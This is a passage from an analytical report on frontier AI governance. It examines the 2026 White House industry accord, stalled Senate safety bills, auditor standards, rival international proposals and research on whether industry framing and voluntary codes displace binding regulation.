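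But the White House's own position is enough to explain the result. The administration opposed new AI legislation, so it was unlikely to offer the companies a regulator with a veto, even if all six had wanted one. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, called the accord a "statement of principles … on behalf of the industry", which suggests that companies had a large part in writing it but doesn't show which ones.

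#### No penalties

The government announced no way to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". When asked why the public should trust them to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI. Duball notes that Trump did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that usually acts against companies for deceiving consumers.

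A broken promise could still have legal consequences. California's attorney general would soon sue OpenAI for allegedly misleading the public about its safety practices, and a company that publicly commits to an auditor and then ignores the findings would make such a case easier. The most specific promises carry the most legal risk, so a company's lawyers have a reason to keep them general.

In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of the companies' decisions.

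The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was more positive. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the accord "in many ways a positive step" that charts a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but noted that it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered. There is a reasonable case for starting this way, since six rivals agreed in a single day to outside checks that Congress had not required. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that the accord was "a start" and not the only thing they would ever do. The accord also states that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps". However, a law that codified its four layers would make audits compulsory but still leave each company to decide on its own releases.

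On the same day, Trump signed an executive order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Campaigners use "superintelligence" for a future technology they want governments to ban. In official American usage, the word now also covers existing AI, such as chatbots that draft emails, which makes a ban on superintelligence sound like a ban on AI.

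### The Senate bill that one objection stopped

While the executives were at the White House, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, tried to pass a stronger measure. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that his bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have had to write safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would have had 30 days to report an incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security.

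The bill would have made review compulsory, but it did not clearly require independent approval. Like the 30-day review in the June executive order, 45 days of access does not by itself include a right to refuse. The bill would have added standards that a company could not rewrite for itself and a legal duty to provide the access.

Warner asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that passes a bill at once unless a senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked the request by objecting. Like the tradition of unanimity in Springdale, the procedure lets one participant keep a proposal from reaching a vote. But Cruz objected publicly and explained why, so this was not a hidden nondecision. Senators also often make such requests knowing that someone will object, to put the objection on record.

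Cruz thought the bill would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and wanted a role for "independent judges". This worry had some basis, because the department had recently forced Anthropic to withdraw two models without publishing its reasons, but a law with written standards could have prevented a repeat. Cruz also wanted any federal law to address the "patchwork" of state laws, stressed the race with China, and said that Congress should not legislate hastily or behind closed doors. The complaint about haste was fair, since the bill did not yet have a number, but the complaint about closed doors applied at least as well to the accord.

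Senator Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor, asked whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price. Huamani and Chan had reported two weeks earlier that OpenAI was putting off its share offering for the year while it worked on safety, so this incentive does not always determine what a company does. Relying on every company to do the same would still be imprudent.

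Congress had considered a still stronger option that month. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Senate negotiators that would have let the federal government block unsafe models, placed AI companies under a duty of care (a legal duty to take reasonable precautions), and overridden state AI laws. The draft therefore contained something close to independent approval and a possible basis for liability, two of the tools that the codes leave out. Whether it would have been a good bargain depends on the details, since states would have lost existing laws in return for a federal power that officials might seldom use.

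By the morning of the White House meeting, bipartisan talks on AI safety had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November election. Cruz said he was still working on a bill about catastrophic risk with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Josh Hawley, who had proposed licensing with Richard Blumenthal in 2023, called for compulsory testing before deployment and planned another bill on AI companies' liability.

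Strong options were therefore on the Senate's agenda in September, in that senators were drafting and debating them, but they were missing from the text that companies signed. When reporters asked Johnson about legislation, he talked about the accord and promised only that lawmakers would "continue to assess and further deliberate". He may well have refused to legislate anyway, but the accord gave him an alternative to cite.

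### Auditors without a common standard

The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs, and the White House published them on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and all of the pledges remain voluntary.

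On this timetable, a company can hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor is supposed to check. An auditor hired early can help show where standards are needed. But each company writes its own internal standards, and the auditor's task under the accord is to find out whether the controls are "operating as intended".

Two companies might test their models' hacking ability in different ways. The first runs the tests on computers with no internet connection. The second leaves the connection open and has staff watch for trouble, which is much more likely to end in a break-in. Both companies can pass their audits if they do what they intended. An auditor could catch the second company's mistake only if a common standard required better isolation, or if the auditor was free to criticise the standard itself.

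The four layers also do not specify who counts as an independent auditor, how much access one should have, or what happens if the auditor and the company disagree. The company chooses the auditor and presumably pays for the audit. An auditor who wants to keep a client has a commercial reason not to be too severe, which is a long-standing problem in financial auditing. Audit firms also benefit from detailed standards, which create more work for them. Their advice on the rules therefore warrants careful examination, but their interest does not make common standards a bad idea.

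Better designs were already available. On 9 September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had signed two laws that create state systems to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors. Anthropic's proposal to assign assessors at random would stop companies from choosing lenient ones. Google wanted established audit firms to begin by checking whether a company had followed its own stated process, which is close to what the accord contains.

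Some companies have gone further on their own. In October Anthropic gave six people from the evaluator METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Evaluators with this access might notice that a test computer has an internet connection before anything goes wrong, but they could not stop the test.

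### What was competing for the agenda in December

By December several governments and campaigns were proposing alternatives to the accord. The three main proposals differ greatly in strength, and the strongest is the least likely to become law soon.

| Proposal | Main contents | Which of the eight tools | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Outlaws superintelligence and its "precursors", and halts advanced development | A pause, enforced by law | Introduced in Congress, not passed |
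| US and Chinese statements | AI should stay under human control | None | Leaders' statements after talks |
| Manchester Compact | Human oversight, disclosure, independent checks, beneficial use | Disclosure; possibly independent approval | Proposed by Britain for 2027 |

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The pause would apply to every developer in the country, and companies would not decide what triggered it, unlike the pauses in their own frameworks. A ban based on a system's traits also avoids the weakness of a compute limit, which better training methods can get around.

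Deciding which traits to list is difficult. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would cover systems people already use. If that is right, the bill goes well beyond the 2023 open letter, which left existing products alone. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. The scope of that ban is unclear because engineers at AI companies already use AI to write much of their code, and a law would have to say when this becomes self-improvement.

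The bill first had to pass Congress, but in mid-September Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on the ban, on a safety bill from Hawley, or on Kennedy's proposal for a way to shut AI systems down. Outside Congress, a new campaign called Team Human was demanding an international agreement to slow AI down, so calls for a common pause had outlasted both the 2023 letter and Anthropic's promise.

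Any such agreement would need China, and the American position on cooperating with China shifted within weeks. At the start of October, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with President Xi, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). When the two met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed on human involvement in all military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this.

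Human control of AI was easy to agree on because nobody is likely to campaign against it. But the phrase does not specify which humans should have control. A model that its developer tests and releases without outside approval is under human control in one sense, and so is a model that a government inspector has to approve. Unlike Anthropic's idea of a treaty like SALT, the statements include no numerical limit and no way to verify compliance. They could still be useful if officials use them to begin negotiating both.

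In Europe, governments and companies issued more texts of this kind. The signatories of Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a diplomatic statement of 10 November, state an ambition to "lay the necessary foundations for safe adoption". This wording treats the problem as how to spread AI safely, which makes a halt seem irrelevant. In early December Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. Companies can be comfortable signing a code they did not write themselves. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reports that the principles were drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that runs conferences on British-American relations.

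The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has made a more ambitious proposal. In a speech of 30 November, which his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure is clearly one of the eight tools. "Independent checks" could mean an auditor who reports to the company's board, as in the White House accord, or a body that can keep a model off the market, as Anthropic proposed. The G20 works by consensus and includes both the United States and China, so Britain would need the agreement of an American administration that has so far declined to give anyone the legal power to block a model.

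## What studies show about industry framing and about codes that displace law

In each case so far, something other than industry influence could also explain why an option is missing. Researchers have looked for more general evidence by interviewing policy experts, coding news articles and Senate hearings, and analysing companies' comments to regulators. This work mostly concerns whether industry frames the debate about AI. The best evidence on the separate question of whether voluntary codes lower the demand for binding rules comes from environmental policy.

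### Does industry frame AI policy?

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews with experts from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States. They did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The lead researcher showed each expert a table of mechanisms of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy. After agenda-setting, the experts most often named direct advocacy (13 interviews), industry's influence on academics (10) and its control over information (9).

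The experts gave examples of agenda-setting, such as companies telling policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose an arms race with China, or that governments should regulate particular uses of AI and leave general-purpose models alone. One expert said that companies "prefer to have fights in the … technical weeds", where they know more than anyone else. If so, companies may benefit from long negotiations over wording even when they lose some of them. Others worried that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the White House commitments of 2023 had in effect set the agenda for regulation, by giving officials a default approach and the impression that developers were already being careful. Wei and colleagues add that this kind of agenda-setting is not always harmful, and that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

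Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but this is less decisive than it sounds because the experts had the term in front of them, with a definition broad enough to cover any attempt to emphasise one problem over another. The number of experts who noticed the mechanism also does not measure how much it changed. Most of them did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, though little such policy existed in early 2024.

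Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, used news coverage instead. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to "ethics washing", and looked for them in 100 articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 came from Reuters. For these, they searched Google News for AI policy stories from around the time of the British, South Korean and French summits, which produced 24,629 results. They kept only Reuters articles with titles containing words such as "OpenAI", "summit" or "antitrust", and sampled 75 of the 181 they judged relevant.

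The team found 249 instances of capture mechanisms. Every forum article contained at least one, as expected, because the researchers had collected articles about capture. In the more informative Reuters sample, 64 of 75 articles did. The results varied greatly with the choice of articles, and lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the forum articles but only 3 percent of the Reuters ones.

Two members of the team labelled each article independently. Their first labels matched exactly in 21 articles, partly overlapped in 44 and did not overlap in 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped any label on which they could not agree. Discussion can correct simple mistakes, such as overlooking evidence, but a different pair of readers might still have reached a different total.

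Many of the 249 instances also have little to do with the agenda. The most common mechanisms included ignoring or misreading existing laws on privacy, copyright, labour and competition, and a company can break copyright law without influencing any code of practice. The arguments the team recorded are more relevant. In 49 of the articles, they found arguments that they thought companies or officials were using to justify capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or is red tape (15). When they labelled a government as adopting industry's framing, the argument was most often about competitiveness. But a government may talk about competitiveness because it wants growth, as France did when it hosted its summit, and readers can seldom tell from a news article where the idea came from.

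Birhane and colleagues urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. Their data cannot support a conclusion that strong, and they do not claim to measure the extent or causes of capture.

#### The order in which people said things

Transcripts are better than news articles for tracing an idea because they record who used it first. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, about 15 hours of testimony, starting with the one where Altman proposed licences. It found that industry witnesses often expressed three beliefs that senators took up: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are building AI that promotes American values.

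The belief in inevitability matters most for pauses and compute limits. Two of the three witnesses at the second hearing, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the open letter asking for a pause. Senator Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush. He dismissed the option as unrealistic without arguing that it would be harmful.

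It is less clear that senators got this belief from industry. An Nvidia executive told the third hearing that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", but Senator Cory Booker had used the same image at the first. Booker may have picked it up from companies elsewhere, or from the newspapers. Leach also concludes that Blumenthal was unwilling to consider limiting the companies' power. Yet Blumenthal and Hawley proposed licensing in September 2023, so someone who thinks a pause is impossible may still want strict rules.

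Leach coded all the statements alone, and another reader might have grouped them differently. The paper is also inconsistent about industry's share of the witnesses. It lists ten industry representatives among sixteen participants in one place and 21 witnesses in another.

#### Safety research as a legal strategy

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that safety techniques can themselves narrow the policy options. They borrow legal scholar Tim Wu's idea that companies use technology both to avoid existing laws and to influence future ones. They say evaluations can influence future laws through a circular argument. Companies present their tests as rigorous enough to show when a model needs more safeguards, which supports the case for voluntary promises based on capability thresholds. Companies also describe the science of testing as young, which supports the case for more research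 and less legislation. That research then makes the tests look more rigorous and the voluntary promises more adequate.

Yew and Judge find both parts of this argument in company documents. Anthropic described evaluations in its safety policy as providing "strong evidence" about what a model can do, while in its response to SB 1047 it called the youth of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI also contributed to a fund for independent research on evaluation.

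Both halves could be true, since a test can be worth running but not good enough to write into a statute. Anthropic's later trouble with its own thresholds suggests the science was immature. The same premise can also support a stronger tool than voluntary promises, such as the liability Anthropic favoured in California.

Yew and Judge do not argue that evaluations are ineffective. Their analysis is conceptual, so it cannot show whether the circular argument persuaded any official. Their best example of a company getting what it wanted is Google's 2021 request that the EU leave open-source software out of the AI Act because it was "critically important to AI innovation". The final Act exempted most open-source software, but universities and volunteer programmers also had reasons to want the exemption.

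#### Who brings evidence to regulators?

If companies win by overwhelming officials with expertise, their written comments should contain a lot of it. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, checked this in 40 consultations on AI by ten US federal agencies. They started with 13,698 comments, excluded short ones and mass campaigns, and used a language model to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664. Businesses wrote 709 of the remaining comments, more than any other group.

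Businesses cited less evidence than any other type of organisation. Comments from government bodies, civil society groups, universities and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. About half of the business comments cited the company's own work, but many comments from other groups also cited their own. More than half of all self-citations came from 38 of the 779 commenters.

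Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments *alone* let companies capture regulators through information. This is evidence against the view that companies overwhelm agencies with studies, but it has less bearing on who sets the agenda. The researchers did not record which policy options the comments favoured. A company can also describe its own systems without citing anybody and leave the legal argument to its trade association. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate that businesses did.

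Comments may also be the wrong place to look. Tran and colleagues cite Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies also choose the question before they invite comments. If an agency asks how developers should test their models, most of the replies will be about testing, whoever writes them.

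Based on this research, companies very likely try to frame AI policy. Transcripts and news reports show officials using many of the same arguments, but it is still unknown how often the officials would have used them anyway.

### Do voluntary codes displace binding rules?

A voluntary code can reduce the demand for a law without changing how anyone sees the problem. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models a polluting industry whose victims can get a law passed only if they first pay to organise and lobby. The companies act first, and can voluntarily clean up just enough that the campaign is no longer worth its cost.

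Suppose a law would be worth $100 million to the public and the campaign for it would cost $30 million. If the companies voluntarily provide $70 million of benefit, the law would add only $30 million, no more than the campaign costs, so the public has no reason to start one. If the campaign would cost $80 million, the companies need to provide only $20 million. People therefore get a weaker code when it is harder for them to organise, which fits Olson's point about scattered consumers.

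In this model, a code that displaces a law need not hurt the public. If the campaign for the law costs $30 million, the public would end up $70 million better off by winning it, and the code leaves the public equally well off. The companies also gain, because they avoid a more expensive law. Maxwell and colleagues also found that American companies reduced toxic emissions faster in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, which is consistent with companies responding to the threat of regulation.

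The public loses if a code is worth less than it seemed. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, note that the benefits of self-regulation depend on companies making a genuine effort and may be smaller than those of government regulation. A code's benefits may also not last. A factory that has installed a filter will probably keep using it, but an AI company can rewrite its safety framework after the campaign for a law has broken up, as Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause showed. The public would then have to pay for a new campaign.

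*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) presents a model in which the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. A two-year delay may be tolerable when a harm builds up slowly, but frontier models can change a great deal in that time.

#### The experiments

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested whether voluntary action by companies makes people less likely to want a law. One of them, writing for Stanford GSB (2019), described the strategy as a way to signal to citizens, activists and politicians that companies are trying to solve the problem themselves and that onerous regulation is therefore unnecessary.

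They surveyed five samples of Americans between 2013 and 2016. Two were samples of activists: 2,374 people connected with the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, and 1,722 people who had signed a petition on climate change. The others were 1,708 members of the general public and two groups of 923 and 608 government officials.

Participants first gave their opinion of a strict law on an environmental issue, such as a requirement for all new cars to get at least 60 miles per gallon by 2020. They then imagined that companies had voluntarily agreed to something weaker, and gave their opinion of the law again. The researchers randomly varied how much the companies promised (50 miles per gallon or 40) and whether all of them took part or only half. The study covered six issues, including bluefin tuna, plastic packaging and wind turbines that kill birds.

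The table shows how much activists' average support for the law, on a scale from 0 to 100, changed after they read their first scenario about each issue.

| Voluntary promise | Audubon affiliates | Petition signers |
|---|---|---|
| All companies, ambitious | −20 | −20 |
| All companies, modest | −15 | −12 |
| Half of companies, ambitious | −6 | −3 |
| Half of companies, modest | −4 | −1 |

Voluntary programmes also made the general public and the officials less likely to want strict laws. In all three groups, the effect was strongest when every company joined.

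Among activists, a modest promise by the whole industry reduced support for a law much more than an ambitious promise by half of it. If the same is true of AI, companies that want to avoid a law have reason to get every major developer to sign a code, even if that means weakening the text to satisfy the least willing one. A conspicuous refusal, such as Meta's refusal to sign the EU code, could then make the code less effective at displacing a law.

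A fall of 20 points could be a reasonable response rather than a sign that the companies fooled anyone. If every new car will reach 50 miles per gallon anyway, a law that requires 60 will achieve less, so a well-informed person might care less about it. Participants were also told to suppose that the companies had taken these steps, so they had no reason to wonder whether the companies would keep their promises.

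Malhotra and colleagues measured opinions right after people read a hypothetical scenario, and those opinions may recover later. Their evidence on officials is also weaker than their evidence on activists. Only 9 percent of invited officials completed the first survey, and only 6 percent completed the second. At least three-quarters of the officials who responded worked in local government, which does not set national fuel standards.

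#### Codes as first drafts of laws

Voluntary codes could also make laws more likely. Once companies have published safety frameworks, officials can see that requiring them is workable, and firms that already comply may want their rivals to bear the same cost. One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies might want to write their existing practices into regulation because competitors would have to match them, while they would avoid new spending themselves.

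The best evidence for this view on public opinion comes from Dana and Nadler. In two studies, they examined how support for legislation changes after companies announce that they are adopting a contested practice, such as switching to cage-free eggs. An announcement might persuade people that companies were dealing with the problem, or it might make them realise that the problem needed regulation. The results suggest that such announcements can increase support for a law, although the effect depends on political orientation.

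The two teams asked about different laws, which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what the companies had announced, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that went much further than the companies' promises. A voluntary code might therefore make people more willing to turn it into law and less willing to go beyond it. SB 53 and the EU code of practice would fit this pattern, since both gave legal backing to safety frameworks without adding licensing or independent approval. But legislators may also have copied the existing frameworks because they were available and seemed sensible.

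If both effects are real, people who want a disclosure law should welcome a voluntary code on disclosure, while people who want licensing have reason to fear it.

No published experiment appears to have tested either effect on AI policy. The environmental results may not carry over, because most people understand overfishing better than they understand a capability threshold, and AI companies' promises compete for attention with news of their accidents. Researchers could test for both effects fairly easily by showing half of a group of state legislators the White House accord of September 2026, then asking all of them about compulsory audits and about independent approval. If codes both encourage and displace laws, the legislators who had read the accord would favour audits more and approval less than the others.

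### What nobody has measured

Even that experiment could not show which policy options governments would have considered without industry influence. Crenson could compare Gary with East Chicago, but researchers have no such comparison for frontier AI. The same few companies lobby in Washington and Brussels and sign the international codes, and governments borrow from one another's texts. A comparison with China can't isolate the effect of lobbying either, because China's political system differs from the American one in so many other ways.

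No published study seems to have followed all eight tools through successive drafts of the codes and recorded who objected to each. This would be difficult because companies and officials often negotiate in private. It would be easier to record which tools are supported or opposed in each of the 2,664 comments that Tran and colleagues collected, and compare the results with what the agencies did next. This would show which proposals disappeared after the consultation and who had made them, but it would miss any option that officials had dismissed before they wrote the question. If an agency did what a company had asked, researchers would still have to find out whether the company had changed the agency's mind or the two had agreed from the start.

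## What the cases share, where they differ, and what explains the omissions

The table shows which of the eight tools appear in the five main texts. "Weaker" means a text contains something close to the tool but without one of its defining features.

| Tool | White House, 2023 | G7 code, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | EU code, 2025 | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-run evaluation | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present |
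| Capability threshold | Absent | Weaker | Present | Present | Absent |
| Disclosure | Present | Present | Present | Present | Absent |
| Liability | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Licensing | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Independent approval | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Compute limit | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Pause | Absent | Absent | Weaker | Weaker | Absent |

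Three cells in the table need explaining. The preamble to the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* calls it "not acceptable" to build systems in ways that pose substantial risks, but sets no risk threshold. At Seoul, each company promised to halt in extreme cases, but would judge for itself when to do so. Under Commitment 4 of the EU code, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a company judges for itself whether a model's risk is acceptable, then decides whether to go on developing, selling or using it. Under both the Seoul promise and the EU code, one company's decision to stop would not bind the others.

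The four empty rows are liability, licensing, independent approval and compute limits. Under these options, the outcome depends respectively on a court, an agency, an outside body and a number that the developer cannot revise. The codes do include thresholds and halts, but in a form that companies could set and apply themselves.

The texts changed most on independent audits, which are not among the eight tools. In July 2023, the Associated Press reported in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) that the commitments called for some third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The EU code later required outside evaluators, and under the 2026 accord each company hires an auditor. The accord still has no penalties, so only the gap in auditing has narrowed.

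Each text borrowed from earlier ones, so the five columns are not independent decisions. Inflection AI, one of the seven companies that accepted the White House commitments, supported the G7 code partly because it would extend those commitments worldwide (Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*). The Seoul text repeats those commitments, and the EU's safety chapter largely follows Seoul. Drafters may therefore have inherited some of the blanks from the list they started with.

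### How options left the menu

In the Seoul text, the pause became a commitment to stop that each company applies to itself. This way of omitting a policy option is easy to miss because the idea of halting remains and only who decides when to halt has changed.

In California, SB 53 replaced SB 1047's harm-based enforcement with disclosure. A developer that publishes a poor safety plan and follows it has probably done most of what SB 53 requires.

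Governments moved the discussion of shared risk thresholds to another forum. After the Seoul summit, the UK government expected proposals "over the coming months", but it also recorded that countries had stressed innovation and inclusivity ahead of the next summit, in France. The French hosts then decided whether thresholds would be on the programme, and nobody had to argue against having them. Postponement can be sensible when technical work remains, but the next host may have other interests.

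The European Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive after its priorities shifted towards simpler rules. Withdrawal is the easiest of the four routes to trace because there is a published proposal, a date and a stated reason.

An option left out of the codes can also return in a different form. The codes never included approval before release, but in June 2026 American officials imposed something like it through export controls, without publishing any criteria.

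### Explaining the omissions

#### The form of a code

Voluntary codes leave out some tools partly because they cannot do what a law does. But they also leave out some tools that don't need a law, and laws lack some of the tools missing from codes.

Licensing requires a law, and liability mostly does too, but independent approval does not. A company can sign a contract that gives an outside evaluator the final decision on a release, and companies are already hiring evaluators under the accord. Companies could also adopt a compute limit without a law, by promising to stay below a set number.

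Rival companies that jointly promise to cap their training may face an antitrust suit, but antitrust law does not stop one company from letting an evaluator veto that company's models. Strictly understood, then, the form of a code explains the empty row for licensing, most of the row for liability and perhaps part of the row for compute limits, but not the absence of approval.

A broader version of the argument is that a voluntary code contains only what every signatory accepts, so the tools that would burden companies most tend to be missing even if nobody lobbies against them. This fits the absence of approval requirements and compute limits well. It also fits the accord. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, pointed out that companies were already taking some of its steps or had already promised them. In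 an international code, governments have to agree as well. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, describe the package that included the G7 code as the first on AI that the group's leaders had agreed on. Governments with different legal systems could hardly have agreed on one licensing scheme at the first attempt, and the code leaves each jurisdiction free to implement it in its own way.

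However, an explanation based on companies' consent still involves industry power. If officials choose a format in which Google or Meta can withhold approval by declining to sign, those companies have a veto whether or not they use it. US Steel had a similar advantage in Gary, where people anticipated its objections. Choosing a voluntary format is therefore a decision about the agenda, and it needs its own explanation.

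The omissions in 2023 had a fairly innocent explanation, since the White House had no statute to apply and the officials involved expected laws to follow. The Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) describes the promises as "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and companies intended to keep them until regulations on "substantially the same issues" took effect. G7 leaders asked companies to follow the G7 code "while governments develop" more lasting rules. In the think tank CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), CNAS's Paul Scharre called the American commitments a valuable step that had to lead to binding regulation. If Congress had soon passed such a law, the gaps in the commitments would have mattered much less.

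The White House chose the same format in 2026 for a different reason. On the day of the accord, Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The Biden administration had written that managing AI's risks "will require new laws", but the accord's signatories said only that "it may make sense to codify these steps".

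The form of a code also cannot explain why proposals that were never codes failed. The senators' licensing framework, the EU liability directive, SB 1047, the independent auditors once considered for the AI Act, and Warner's safety board would all have bound companies without their consent. In each case, someone with legal authority rejected a stronger tool or failed to adopt it.

Some binding laws contain measures that the codes lack. China's rules require approval before a public launch, and the EU's revised product law includes strict liability for software. Western lawmakers could have gone much further in the laws written specifically for developers of advanced models, but they mostly chose to stay close to the codes. The AI Act, SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 rely mainly on companies' own assessments and on disclosure, although the AI Act adds a power to recall models, which no voluntary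 code could create.

In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter described it as one way of complying with the Act. Explaining why the code lacks independent approval therefore requires explaining why lawmakers left independent approval out of the Act.

#### Industry framing, and industry drafting

If industry sets the agenda, the texts should resemble what companies proposed, and the missing options should be ones companies opposed. The accord fits this pattern best. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation involving Meta's Mark Zuckerberg around the time of the state dinner for President Xi. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) identifies the other person as House Speaker Mike Johnson. Zuckerberg then talked to Nvidia's Jensen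 Huang and circulated a draft before the White House lunch, where Huang helped gather support.

Meta opposed review before release, and the accord does not include it. This account rests on anonymous sources, and Meta declined to comment to Politico, but Semafor and Politico reported much the same story. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text, so Zuckerberg did not write it alone. When reporters later asked Speaker Johnson about legislation, he talked about the accord, which had begun in his own conversation with a company's chief executive.

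Writing the first draft is a different kind of power from framing because it works even if nobody changes their view of the problem. The accord also includes some framing, since its signatories declare that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which makes self-policing look natural. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to write updated standards. The same companies may therefore write the next draft.

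Other cases count against this explanation. In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft asked for licensing and did not get it. In 2026 Anthropic asked for an agency that could block releases, also without success. European drafters resisted industry on outside evaluation too. According to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*, technology trade bodies singled out "burdensome" external risk assessments when the third draft appeared, but the final code requires independent evaluators. The evidence for industry influence is good when "industry" means a particular company that has a draft ready, but much weaker when it means a bloc with one position.

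The treatment of fundamental rights in the EU code could support either view. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general purpose AI code*, the drafters moved these rights out of the core list of risks because developers cannot know about many of the uses of a general-purpose model. They reasoned that the companies that build products on the model should be responsible for those uses. Microsoft and IBM had long argued for regulating uses instead of the technology, but this is also a sensible way to divide responsibility.

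#### Governments that want to win

If governments' wish to compete explains the omissions, we would expect officials to reject strong tools even when companies ask for them. September 2026 is the best test because companies and the government disagreed. Several leading developers called for a slowdown, and President Trump refused. Rugaber and colleagues quote him describing a race with no "second place" and asking, of cooperation with China, "Why would I want to do anything?" The widened French summit and the 2023 paper in which France, Germany and Italy proposed self-regulation also fit this explanation.

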